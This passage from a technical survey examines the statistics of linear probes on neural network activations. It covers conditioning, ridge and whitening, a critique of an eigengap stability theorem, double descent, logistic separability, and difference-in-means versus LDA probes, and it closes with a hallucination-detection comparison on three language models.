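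In their experiments on tabular data, the difference-in-means probe was the most stable for a given amount of computation. Its variance from the random examples is tr(Σ)/N, where Σ is now the covariance of those examples. Computing the probe doesn't require inverting a matrix, so directions with little variance don't make it unstable.

### Gradient descent, scaling and ridge regularisation

Conditioning also affects how long a probe takes to train. Gradient descent can be very slow even though the problem is convex. For squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the eigenvalue. Training diverges if η exceeds 2/λ for the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01, a step size of 0.01 removes all the error along the first eigenvector in one step. Each step removes only one ten-thousandth of the remaining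 error along the second, so reducing that error tenfold takes about 23,000 steps.

Stopping training early reduces accuracy only slightly when the concept varies mainly along the strong direction. But a probe stopped early may perform near chance if the concept varies only along the weak direction, and the researcher may then wrongly conclude that the concept cannot be read linearly from the layer.

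The usual remedy is to standardise the activations by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) does this to improve the conditioning of the optimisation. Standardising doesn't change whether the classes are linearly separable or what unpenalised least squares predicts. But it removes only differences in scale between individual activations, so the covariance matrix of two standardised activations with a correlation of 0.9998 still has a condition number of about 10,000.

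Whitening goes further by rotating the activations onto the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which makes the condition number 1. It also enlarges directions that contain only noise. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) illustrates this with a representation built from three variables and a little noise. The three variables explain more than 95% of the variance when whitening keeps three components, but less than 30% when it keeps 64.

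Whitening can also remove information about similarity when there are fewer training examples than dimensions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proves that, if the n centred training examples span n − 1 dimensions, full whitening puts every pair at the same distance, so distances no longer indicate which examples resemble each other. Larsson (2026), in *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets*, cites a 2021 finding by Wadia and colleagues that whitening can reduce or prevent generalisation. Whitening can still help sometimes, such as when a correlated feature dominates the variance.

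Ridge regression changes both the training speed and the fitted weights. Adding 1 to eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01 lowers the condition number from 10,000 to 100. It also multiplies the fitted weight on the weak direction by 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The standard error of that weight falls from 0.32 to about 0.003, but a true weight of 0.1 is now estimated as about 0.001 on average. The fitted direction is now reproducible, but it has almost no component along the weak direction, even if the concept depends on it.

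If the two classes are equally common, the ridge direction approaches the difference between the class means as the penalty grows. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) relates least-squares and difference-in-means probes through a similar family, continuum regression. The least-squares probe is at one end of this family and maximises prediction alone. The difference in means gives equal weight to prediction and variance. At the other end, the labels no longer matter, and the direction is the one with the most variance.

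### Huang's eigengap theorem

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a condition that a researcher could check before trusting a probe. It concerns the second-moment matrix

Γ = E[h(x)h(x)ᵀ],

which resembles the covariance matrix except that it does not subtract the mean. Huang calls it the "Fisher operator", although it is not the classical Fisher information. Let U be the subspace spanned by its k leading eigenvectors. The eigengap, written gap below, is the k-th eigenvalue minus the next one.

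A researcher has only an estimate of Γ, computed from n examples. The estimation error Δ is the largest factor by which the difference between the estimate and Γ stretches any vector. The leading eigenvectors of the estimate span a subspace Û, and the theorem compares a probe restricted to Û with the best probe restricted to U.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The activations have finite moments, so that Γ exists.
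- The eigengap is positive. Otherwise U is not unique.
- The activation vectors have length at most B, or at least have light tails, so that a few extreme examples cannot dominate the estimate.
- Few inputs lie close to the decision boundary. The probability that the best probe's score is between −t and t is at most C·t^κ, for some positive constants C and κ. This is the Tsybakov margin condition. With κ = 1, halving the width of the band halves the bound.

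The theorem has three parts. The first bounds the largest angle θ between the two subspaces by sin θ ≤ Δ/gap. The second bounds the share of inputs on which the two probes disagree by a constant times (B·Δ/gap)^κ. The third states that this share falls like n^(−κ/2), up to logarithmic factors, once n is at least of order (log d)/gap². Huang summarizes the result as a rule that a probe is stable if Δ is smaller than the eigengap.

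The proof combines three standard tools. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far an eigenspace can turn when the matrix changes by Δ. Intuitively, a small error can easily swap two directions only if their variances are almost equal. If the subspace turns by θ, the score of an activation vector of length at most B changes by at most (1 + √2)·B·sin θ. A label can flip only if the original score was smaller than this change, and the Tsybakov condition limits how many inputs have such small scores. A matrix version of Bernstein's inequality shows that Δ shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

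Suppose B, C and κ are all 1, the eigengap is 0.1 and Δ is 0.02. The sine of the angle is then at most 0.2, the scores change by at most 0.48, and the probes disagree on at most 48% of inputs. The guarantee is weak even though the error is only a fifth of the gap. Once Δ exceeds about 41% of the gap, the bound is vacuous, although the probe would still count as stable under Huang's rule.

### Problems with the theorem

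The stated angle bound is not quite correct. Suppose Γ has variances of 1 and 0.1 along two axes, while the estimate has 0.54 and 0.56 along the same axes. Then Δ is 0.46 and the gap is 0.9, so the bound limits the sine to 0.51. But the estimate's leading direction is the other axis, so the sine is 1. A known variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem gives a correct bound, with 2Δ/gap on the right-hand side. The rule should therefore require Δ to be less than half the gap.

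The step from angles to scores is also flawed because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. If the software returns −u instead of u, the subspace is the same and the angle is zero, but a probe that keeps its old weight on this coordinate reverses every label. With several eigenvectors, arbitrary rotations inside the subspace cause the same problem. Aligning the two sets of eigenvectors first would fix the argument, but that requires knowing U. In practice, a researcher would refit the weights using labels.

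The theorem does not cover this fitting step, because the probe it analyses already has the optimal weights for the true subspace. The calculation uses no labels, so n is the number of unlabelled activation vectors and cannot be used to decide how many labels to collect. Estimating k weights from labels adds a further error.

Nothing in Γ depends on the labels either, so we can only assume that the leading eigenspace contains the concept. In a layer with variances of 100 and 0.01, the eigengap is large and the estimated leading direction is stable. But if the concept varies only along the weak direction, a probe restricted to the leading direction will consistently perform at chance. The theorem does not capture this failure because it bounds only disagreement with the best probe inside U.

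The overall covariance matrix keeps label-related structure, contrary to Huang's argument that the second-moment matrix Γ keeps this structure and the covariance matrix would remove it. If two equally common classes have means m + v and m − v, then Γ is the within-class covariance plus mmᵀ plus vvᵀ. Subtracting the overall mean removes mmᵀ, which does not distinguish the classes, and keeps vvᵀ, which does. If m is large, the leading eigenvector of Γ mostly points towards the average activation and may have little to do with the concept.

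The sample-size condition wrongly depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation multiplies the eigengap by four and so divides (log d)/gap² by 16, even though the data contain the same information. The full bound in Huang's appendix avoids this problem because it includes a variance term v, which grows by a factor of 16 and cancels the change. The short version does not show v, which can be as large as B² times the largest eigenvalue.

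This omission matters in wide layers. With 4,096 activations of typical size 1, B is about 64. Suppose every activation vector has this length, the largest eigenvalue is 400, and the eigengap is 40. The appendix's condition then requires about 355,000 examples at 95% confidence, while (log d)/gap² is about 0.005.

An ordinary probe can be stable even when the eigengap is small. If the activations vary equally in all directions, every eigengap is zero and Huang's theorem gives no guarantee. Least squares still has an excess risk of s²d/(n − d − 1) and estimates its weights equally well in every direction. The eigengap matters for probes that first project the activations onto leading eigenvectors, which standard logistic and ridge probes do not do. Huang describes the condition as sufficient rather than necessary.

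### Simulations and the practical check

Huang tested the theorem on synthetic data from Gaussian and Student-t mixtures, with 100 to 1,000 examples. Student-t distributions have heavier tails than Gaussian ones, so they produce extreme values much more often. In the plotted results, the sine of the angle always stayed below Δ/gap. This is compatible with the counterexample because random errors rarely take the worst possible form. The estimation error followed the expected 1/√n rate for Gaussian data, but heavy tails disrupted it.

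Huang also reports a sharp transition in misclassification risk near 500 examples, but the text describes a sharp rise and the figure's caption describes a drop. The theorem implies that the bound on risk should fall with more examples, following a smooth power law until it saturates, so it doesn't predict a sudden transition.

In simulations, clipping extreme values made little difference for Gaussian data but helped with Student-t data. The best cut-off was consistently between the 51st and 53rd percentiles, but Huang's practical guide recommends searching only between the 80th and 98th, which would miss it.

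To apply the rule to a real layer, the guide estimates Δ by splitting the data in two, computing Γ on each half and halving the difference. This estimate is about the right size. The eigengap is less reliable, because it also has to be estimated from the sample, and random variation makes sample eigenvalues differ even when the true ones are equal. For two-dimensional Gaussian activations with equal variance in every direction, the true gap is zero and the leading direction is arbitrary, but the check still passes about 60% of the time in large samples. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the false gap and the estimated error shrink at the same rate. False passes should be rarer in wide layers, where neighbouring sample eigenvalues lie closer together relative to Δ.

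Huang suggests using the check on networks such as BERT and ResNet but does not test it on any real network.

### The conditioning of hidden-layer feature matrices

A theorem guaranteeing that hidden layers are well conditioned would make some of these checks unnecessary. The closest results concern the feature matrix F, which has one row of activations per example. Its smallest singular value measures how close a weighted sum of the rows can get to zero when the squared weights sum to one.

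*Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2020) proves such a bound for deep ReLU networks with independent Gaussian weights. Under its conditions, the square of the smallest singular value is of the same order as the squared length of a single activation vector, so no example's activation vector is close to a linear combination of the others. The layer under study needs a width of order N·log N·log(N/δ) for N examples and failure probability δ, though earlier layers can be much narrower. If the unspecified constant in this width requirement were 1, a layer with 4,096 activations would cover only about 110 examples at δ = 0.05.

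*Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski, 2026) shows that fewer neurons are enough for the weaker property that the examples are linearly independent. The result applies to one random layer and inputs whose directions differ by an angle of at least θ. Until the N examples are independent, each new neuron adds a dimension with probability at least θ/(4π), so the expected number of neurons required is at most 4πN/θ. For 1,200 inputs at least 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) apart, the bound is about 151,000 neurons.

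Related bounds also require wide layers. *Analyzing the Neural Tangent Kernel of Periodically Activated Coordinate Networks* (2024) covers cosine activations and requires at least as many neurons as examples. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) also assumes Gaussian weights and a width that grows faster than the number of examples.

Even where these theorems apply, they do not ensure that the probe's weights are well determined, because they bound the N × N matrix FFᵀ, which compares examples with each other. The stability of the weights depends on the d × d matrix FᵀF. When d exceeds N, some eigenvalues of FᵀF are zero however well conditioned FFᵀ is, and a full-rank F lets the probe fit even random labels. Becchetti and colleagues also derive a minimum margin for every possible labelling. When the smallest singular value is comparable to the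 length R of an activation vector, this margin is of order R/√N, which is too narrow for the margin bounds to guarantee anything.

Researchers have measured the conditioning of activations in trained networks but have not proved theorems about it. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some layers of GPT-2 models had badly conditioned activation covariance, with variance concentrated in a few directions, while other layers were considerably better conditioned. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, found that language models trained with different batch sizes had systematically different activation spectra even when they reached the same loss. A model's performance is therefore a poor guide to its conditioning, and a researcher who wants to interpret a probe's direction has to measure the spectrum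 of the layer being probed.

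## Exact error formulas when examples and dimensions are comparable

A typical probing dataset has a few thousand labelled examples from a layer with a few thousand activations. Classical statistics keeps the number of activations d fixed and lets the number of examples n grow, so every estimate converges to its true value. This limit poorly describes a probe with n = 5,120 and d = 4,096. Even if the activations are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of their sample covariance matrix range from about 0.011 to 3.6. The sample covariance matrix therefore has a condition number above 300, although the true condition number is 1. Increasing both n and d tenfold would give the same spread.

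In proportional asymptotics, the number of examples n and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio, so the ratio's effect on the error does not vanish in the limit. The random fluctuations average out, leaving formulas that depend on the ratio. These formulas give the error itself, whereas the general learning bounds give only an upper limit. However, the formulas require much more detailed assumptions about the data.

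*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) derives exact error formulas for a linear probe on compressed activations. Although the formulas are derived for an infinite limit, they closely matched simulations with 500 dimensions and about 300 examples in each stage.

### A model of pretraining and probing

The model has two stages. The first, which stands in for pretraining, applies principal component analysis (PCA) to N unlabelled inputs and keeps only the m directions along which they vary most. The second uses least squares to fit a linear function of the m retained coordinates to n new labelled examples. If m exceeds n, many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and the method uses the shortest one.

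The inputs follow a spiked covariance model. They are Gaussian with mean zero and have variance λ > 1 along one direction v, called the spike, and variance 1 along every perpendicular direction. The covariance matrix is therefore

Σ = I + (λ − 1)vvᵀ.

The labelled inputs have the same form but may have a different spike q, with variance λ′. Each label is w\*·x plus noise of variance s², where w\* is the vector of true weights.

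The overlaps between these directions are the cosines of the angles between v and q (r), between w\* and v (r_v), and between w\* and q (r_q). The concept varies only along the pretraining spike if r_v = 1, and finding that spike gives no information about the concept if r_v = 0.

PCA can find the spike only if N is greater than d/(λ − 1)². Below that threshold, the leading component is no better than a random direction. With d = 4,096 and λ = 5, the threshold is 256 inputs, and the squared cosine between the leading component and the spike is about 0.38 at N = 1,024, 0.75 at 4,096 and 0.97 at 40,960. Huang's theorem only bounds this kind of error in terms of the eigengap, which is λ − 1 here.

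### Missing signal, leaked signal and variance

The theorem gives the limit of the expected squared distance between the fitted weights and w\*. With W for the squared length of w\*, it is

W(1 − π) + W·a²·π_q + V·(W·u + s²).

The first term is the missing signal, and π is the share of w\*'s squared length in directions the labelled data can identify. When m is below n, the data can identify every retained direction, so the missing signal is the part of w\* that PCA discarded. When m is above n, the n examples do not span the retained directions, so some of the retained signal is missing too.

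The second term is the leaked signal. PCA may split the spike q between the retained and discarded coordinates, which makes the two groups correlated. The regression then credits retained coordinates with some of the effect of discarded ones. The size of the leak is

a = (λ′ − 1)·b / (1 + (λ′ − 1)·k),

where k is the share of q's squared length that PCA retains and b is the inner product of q with the discarded part of w\*, divided by the length of w\*. π_q is the identifiable share of q's squared length.

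The leak, which Njaradi and colleagues describe as a spurious signal, makes the weights less accurate but can make predictions more accurate, because the retained coordinates carry information about the discarded ones they correlate with. Suppose v, q and w\* all point the same way, W = 9, λ = λ′ = 5, and PCA keeps one component with a squared cosine of 0.75 to the spike. With plenty of labels, the leak raises the squared weight error from 2.25 to 2.67 but lowers the excess risk from 4.5 to 2.8. The leak here helps a researcher who only needs predictions but hurts one who wants to interpret the direction.

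The third term is the variance. Label noise contributes s². The quantity W·u is the variance of whatever part of the discarded signal the retained coordinates cannot predict, which acts as additional noise. The factor V multiplies both:

- V = m/(n − m) if m < n
- V = n/(m − n) if m > n.

For m < n this is the least-squares formula from the previous section, with m in place of d. Suppose the probe uses m = 512 components and PCA has discarded none of the signal. With 640 examples, V is 512/128, so the variance term is 4 times the noise variance. With 5,120 examples, V is 512/4,608, so the variance term is about 0.11 times the noise variance.

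The formula goes to infinity at m = n. Just below that point, some combination of the m coordinates hardly varies in the sample, although it varies normally in new data. At 640 examples, the smallest sample eigenvalue is about 0.011, compared with a true value of 1. Least squares divides by this small number, so a little label noise produces a very large weight. Above m = n, more dimensions allow a shorter weight vector that still fits every label, so the variance falls again.

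This second fall in error is called double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces it with a linear model, although researchers often discuss it as a puzzle about large neural networks, and traces it back at least to work by Opper three decades before its modern introduction. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) places the peak for linear models where the number of examples equals the input dimension. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, Bach (2024) proves that the curve also appears with random projections instead of principal components, as the number of projections varies for a fixed regression problem.

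Because of the peak, adding labels can make a probe on a fixed layer worse. With all 4,096 activations and no penalty, V is 1 at 2,048 examples and about 20 at 3,900. A researcher plotting accuracy against dataset size might see accuracy drop and conclude that the concept is hard to read, when the fitting method caused the drop.

Training error can be low even when test error is high. If PCA discards no signal, the expected training error is s²(1 − m/n) for m < n and zero otherwise. With 512 components and 640 examples, the training error is 0.2 times the noise variance and the test error is 5 times.

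A ridge penalty removes the peak. If the penalty adds 0.1 to every eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, the ridge version of the theorem gives a variance factor of about 1.1 at m = n, instead of infinity. At 640 examples and 512 components, the factor falls from 4 to just under 1. The penalty also shrinks the weights, which adds some bias. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is not expected when training uses regularisation or early stopping, so well-tuned probes should rarely show it.

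### When compression helps

The excess prediction risk equals the squared weight error plus (λ′ − 1) times the squared error along q. The second term accounts for the extra variance along q.

Suppose a probe is trained on a layer with 4,096 activations, using 1,200 labelled examples and unlimited unlabelled data. The two spikes coincide, with λ = 5, and W = 9, s² = 1 and r_v² = 0.75, so a quarter of w\*'s squared length lies outside the spike. A probe that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 36. The leak is zero because PCA recovers the spike exactly.

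| Components kept | Missing signal | Variance | Extra error along the spike | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.00 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 600 | 1.92 | 2.92 | 0 | 4.84 |
| 1,140 | 1.62 | 49.9 | 0 | 51.5 |
| 2,400 | 2.72 | 1.93 | 0.75 | 5.40 |
| 4,096 | 3.79 | 0.41 | 2.86 | 7.06 |

Keeping only the leading component is best here, even though it discards a real part of the signal. The other components cost more in variance than they contribute. With more labels this reverses. In this example, once n exceeds d, the excess risk either rises or falls steadily with m, so the best choice is always one of the two extremes. Full activations become the better choice when d/n falls below

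S(1 − r_v²) / (1 + S(1 − r_v²)),

where S = W/s² is the signal-to-noise ratio. With S = 9 and r_v² = 0.75 this is 0.69, which corresponds to about 5,900 labels.

When unlabelled data are limited, Njaradi and colleagues find three regimes for a concept aligned with the spike. If labelled and unlabelled data are both scarce, PCA cannot find the spike reliably, and it is better not to compress. With plenty of unlabelled data and few labels, strong compression works best. With many labels, compression again helps little. A stronger spike or a better-aligned concept widens the range in which compression helps. A higher signal-to-noise ratio narrows it, as does a ridge penalty, because the penalty already controls the variance.

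The same formulas show how much one more unlabelled example reduces error relative to one more labelled example. With S = 9, λ = 5 and perfect alignment, the unlabelled example reduces error more across a broad region that covers moderate to large amounts of unlabelled data.

For example, suppose a concept is perfectly aligned with the spike in a layer with 4,096 activations, again with W = 9 and s² = 1. A probe on the leading component needs only a few hundred labels to estimate its single weight. Its remaining excess risk comes from error in the component, and falls from about 11 at N = 1,024 to 2.8 at N = 4,096 and 0.28 at N = 40,960. An unpenalised probe on all the activations would need about 18,700 labels to reach 0.28. If the concept does not vary along the spike, the leading component is not useful, however much unlabelled data is available.

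Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, tested compression on frozen features from three image classifiers, using 5,000 training images from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. With correct labels, keeping all or nearly all the principal components worked best. When they replaced 40% of the training labels with wrong ones, a probe on all 1,280 features of EfficientNet-B0 reached 49% accuracy on clean test labels, while a probe on about 60 principal components reached 85%. Random projections gave roughly 40% to 75% of the benefit of PCA, so much of the gain came simply from having fewer dimensions.

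But the full probe in that comparison used a default ridge penalty. When Wang and Zhang tuned the penalty on clean validation data, the full probe beat the best compressed probe in all six noisy settings, by 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. A researcher with a validation set should therefore tune the penalty before trying PCA.

### Assumptions and the check on Pythia

The exact formulas assume Gaussian inputs, a single spike, a linear target and squared loss, and they use principal components in place of a trained network. The theorem covers both estimation error and the approximation error caused by the missing signal. It allows the data distribution to change between pretraining and probing, but assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

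Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) develops a high-dimensional theory of ridge regression for arbitrary fixed representations. Njaradi and colleagues replaced PCA with autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input from a compressed version. In their simulations, the best compressed size differed from the theoretical one by an average of 7% of the number of dimensions for both PCA and linear autoencoders. Non-linear autoencoders departed noticeably more from the theory, with an average difference of 16%.

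They also probed Pythia-70M, a small language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, using SST-2, a dataset of sentences labeled by positive or negative sentiment. At each of ten checkpoints, they ran PCA on the final layer's 512 activations for pretraining text and projected the SST-2 activations onto the top m components. They then trained probes on 100 to 67,349 sentences. They used the number of training steps as a stand-in for N.

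With 2,000 labelled sentences, checkpoints from later in training did best with stronger compression. With the largest datasets, little or no compression was best. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts. At about 100 sentences, the best m was large again, although it varied more between runs. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to weak alignment between sentiment and the dominant directions, but they did not measure that alignment independently.

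Noise also changed the best number of components in the predicted direction. Assigning random labels to 80% of the SST-2 training sentences lowered it from 327 to 154 on average. The best number also fell for most of the other eight language tasks tested, but it rose for WNLI, the smallest one.

The check does not test the formulas' numerical predictions. The probes used cross-entropy loss, weight decay and early stopping, so the variance factor does not apply to them directly and the peak at m = n should be weak or absent. The check also does not measure how many unlabelled examples it takes to replace a labelled one, because a later checkpoint has different activations, whereas a larger N in the theory only improves the estimate of a fixed covariance matrix.

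Njaradi and colleagues also report that using the best m always worked at least as well as using the full activations. This result is almost guaranteed, because they chose m on the same 872 validation sentences they used for the comparison, and the options included all 512 components.

### When logistic regression has no solution

Most probes for yes-or-no concepts use logistic regression, which has its own threshold. If a hyperplane separates the training data, scaling up its weights always makes the observed labels more probable, so no finite weights are best and the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. Software still returns a probe, but its weights depend on when the optimiser stopped.

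Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, calculated when this happens. They assume Gaussian activations and labels that follow a logistic model, meaning that the log-odds of a positive label are a linear function of the activations. Let γ be the standard deviation of these log-odds, which measures the strength of the signal. For balanced classes, the threshold is

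h(γ) = min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²],

where Z and X are independent standard Gaussian variables, and V is X multiplied by a label of +1 or −1 whose log-odds of being +1 are γX. In the limit, the estimate exists with probability 1 if d/n is below h(γ), and with probability 0 if d/n is above it.

The proof is geometric. Only one direction in the activations carries signal, and the others are noise. Each noise direction gives a list of n random numbers, one per example, and these lists span a random subspace of n-dimensional space. The data are separable if some list in that subspace can correct every mistake that the signal direction leaves. As d grows, the subspace quite suddenly becomes large enough to do this.

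With no signal, h is 1/2, which is Cover's result for random labels. As the signal grows, h falls towards zero because fewer mistakes remain to correct. At γ = 5, the best possible linear probe is right about 89% of the time, and h is about 0.185. In a layer with 4,096 activations, up to about 22,000 training examples are then almost certainly separable, compared with about 8,200 for random labels.

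Unbalanced classes are also easier to separate. With no signal and 90% positives, the threshold for d/n is 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 examples, the estimate always existed when d/n was below 0.24 and never existed when it was above 0.28. The covariance matrix makes no difference as long as it is invertible, because rescaling or rotating the activations does not affect separability. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the phase transition to elliptical distributions, which can have heavier tails than Gaussian ones, and to other models for yes-or-no labels.

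100% training accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concept is linearly separable. In the example with γ = 5, a probe trained on 15,000 examples would fit every label, although even the best linear probe gets about one new example in ten wrong. The perfect fit does show that the labels are related to the activations, but a perfect fit on fewer than 8,000 examples would not show even that. At 100,000 examples, a perfect fit would imply, under the same model, that the best linear probe is wrong on at most about 2% of inputs.

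A probe can still be useful when training has no finite solution. On separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps increasing the weights, but their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) uses that classifier to analyse gradient descent, and shows that the classifier's test error can again follow a double-descent curve. But the growing weights push the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, so these probabilities greatly overstate how likely the probe is to be right.

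A ridge penalty restores a finite solution, and its strength affects the probe's accuracy and stability. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that labelled activations from language models are often nearly separable. They compared logistic probes with a tuned penalty to probes with a fixed weak one, on six models and six datasets. At the best layer, tuning raised average accuracy by 3.1 percentage points to 86.6%. It also made the probe's direction more stable. When they repeatedly dropped a fifth of the training data, the median cosine between the resulting directions was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one.

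## Class means, noisy covariance and hallucination detection

The difference-in-means probe is the simplest linear probe, because fitting it only requires averaging the activations of each class and subtracting one average from the other. For Gaussian classes, its error has a short formula. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) can do much better by accounting for how activations vary within each class, but it has to estimate a large covariance matrix. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares both kinds of probe on language models and concludes that hallucinations appear in the activations mainly as a difference between two class means. The theory supports part of this conclusion but also implies that one of the paper's main experiments could have had only one outcome.

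### The error of a difference-in-means probe

Suppose both classes are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and their means are a distance D apart. The best probe projects the activations onto the line through the two means and puts its threshold halfway between them. It misclassifies an example when noise moves it more than D/2 towards the other class. This happens with probability Φ(−D/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. For D = 2, the best possible error is 16%.

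A researcher with n examples, half from each class, has to estimate the means. Each estimated mean has an error variance of 2/n in every direction, so their difference has 4/n. Over d directions, the squared length of the error adds up to about 4d/n. In a wide layer this error is almost perpendicular to the true difference, so it adds noise to the scores without moving the classes further apart. The probe's error rate is therefore about

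Φ(−D² / (2√(D² + 4d/n))).

With D = 2 and d = 4,096, the error is 38% at n = 400, 24% at n = 4,096 and 17% at n = 40,960. The number of examples matters less when the classes are far apart. With D = 6, 400 examples are enough for an error of 2%, even though the layer has ten times as many dimensions as examples. Dobriban and Wager (2015) obtain the formula in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* as a special case of a theorem about n and d growing together. The formula goes back to Soviet work of the 1960s.

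### Effective dimension

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class and δ the true difference between the means. The estimation error now has covariance 4Σ/n, so it is largest where the activations vary most, and the error rate becomes about

Φ(−D² / (2√(δᵀΣδ + 4 tr(Σ²)/n))).

The sum of the squared eigenvalues, tr(Σ²), replaces the number of dimensions d. Suppose 100 directions have variance 1, the other 3,996 have variance 0.001, and the class means differ only along the strong directions. Then tr(Σ²) is about 100, and 400 examples give an error of 19% instead of 38%. Ying and colleagues estimate that a layer of 8,192 dimensions has fewer than 100 effective dimensions, which suggests that a few hundred labels may often be enough to train a useful probe.

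*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) measures effective dimension with the participation ratio, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), which does not depend on the scale of the activations. The ratio equals k if k directions have equal variance and the rest have none. The paper studies a classifier that averages a few examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. This is a difference-in-means probe with its threshold at the midpoint. The paper's formula for the classifier's error closely matched experiments on ResNet-50 with one, two or five examples of each new category.

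In Li and colleagues' formula, a higher dimension reduces the error because the distance between the means stays fixed relative to the overall spread of a class. For example, if variance is 1 in every direction and D² is always a tenth of d, then with five examples per class the error is 24% for 100 dimensions and 8% for 400. This is consistent with the formula above, in which extra dimensions add only noise if D itself does not change.

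A low effective dimension reduces the number of examples needed to estimate the means, but a difference-in-means probe can still be inaccurate even with unlimited data. Suppose the means differ by 2 along each of two directions, one with variance 100 and the other with variance 1. The probe weights both directions equally, so noise along the first obscures the difference along the second, and its error is 42%. A probe that mostly ignored the noisy direction would have an error of 16%.

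### LDA and the cost of estimating a covariance matrix

LDA finds this better probe by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance. In the example, this changes the weights from (2, 2) to (0.02, 2). If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other classifier has a lower error. Marks and Tegmark introduced both probes to truthfulness research as "mass-mean" probes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) points out that the version with the inverse covariance is equivalent to LDA.

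In practice, LDA has to use the sample covariance. Even when the true variances are all 1, as in the previous section, the sample eigenvalues spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², by the Marchenko–Pastur law. Like least squares, LDA inverts the sample covariance, so it relies most on directions whose variance the sample underestimates.

Dobriban and Wager's theorem gives the cost of this. Let M be the distance between the means after rescaling every direction to variance 1. For n > d, the error of LDA is about

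Φ(−√(1 − d/n) · M² / (2√(M² + 4d/n))).

The factor √(1 − d/n) reflects the loss from estimating the covariance. A decaying spectrum does not reduce it, because LDA treats all directions equally, so the loss again depends on the full dimension d.

The table applies the two formulas to a layer with 4,096 activations and D = 2. In the uneven case, half the directions have variance 0.1 and half have 1.9, and the difference between the means has no preferred direction.

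| Examples | Equal variances: difference in means | Equal variances: LDA | Uneven variances: difference in means | Uneven variances: LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 23% | 37% | 26% | 17% |
| 8,192 | 21% | 28% | 23% | 6% |
| 40,960 | 17% | 18% | 18% | 2% |

When all variances are equal, LDA has nothing to correct and only adds noise. When they are unequal, it easily outperforms the class-mean probe once n is somewhat larger than d. When n < d, the sample covariance has no inverse, so plain LDA is undefined.

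Shrinkage is a compromise between the two probes. It pulls the sample covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting it, much as ridge regression adds a constant to every eigenvalue. In Dobriban and Wager's simulations with 500 examples and 500 dimensions, plain LDA failed, but a little shrinkage worked quite well when the activations were strongly correlated.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested probes ranging from the difference in means to LDA on three language models. They added λ times the identity to the within-class covariance and varied λ. A very large λ gives the difference in means. A very small λ approaches LDA if the covariance can be inverted. If it can't, the direction instead approaches the part of the mean difference orthogonal to all within-class variation. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the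 probes worked best when λ was near the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means.

Sadeghi and Becker also explain how the difference between class means, δ, is related to the LDA direction, which best separates the classes, even though the two can look very different. The overall covariance is the within-class covariance plus a multiple of δδᵀ, so multiplying it by the LDA direction gives a multiple of δ. This explains why, as mentioned earlier, the activation patterns of trained probes closely match the difference between class means.

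### Hallucination detection in three models

Lee and colleagues applied these probes to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used a paired-example design, in which a model reads existing factual and hallucinated answers instead of writing its own. The examples came from TruthfulQA (4,135), HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848), and the probes read the activations at the last token. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset, each at its best layer.

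| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference alone | 0.834 |
| Mean difference and four other directions | 0.891 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 (ridge) penalty | 0.952 |
| The same after whitening | 0.790 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean difference | 0.499 |

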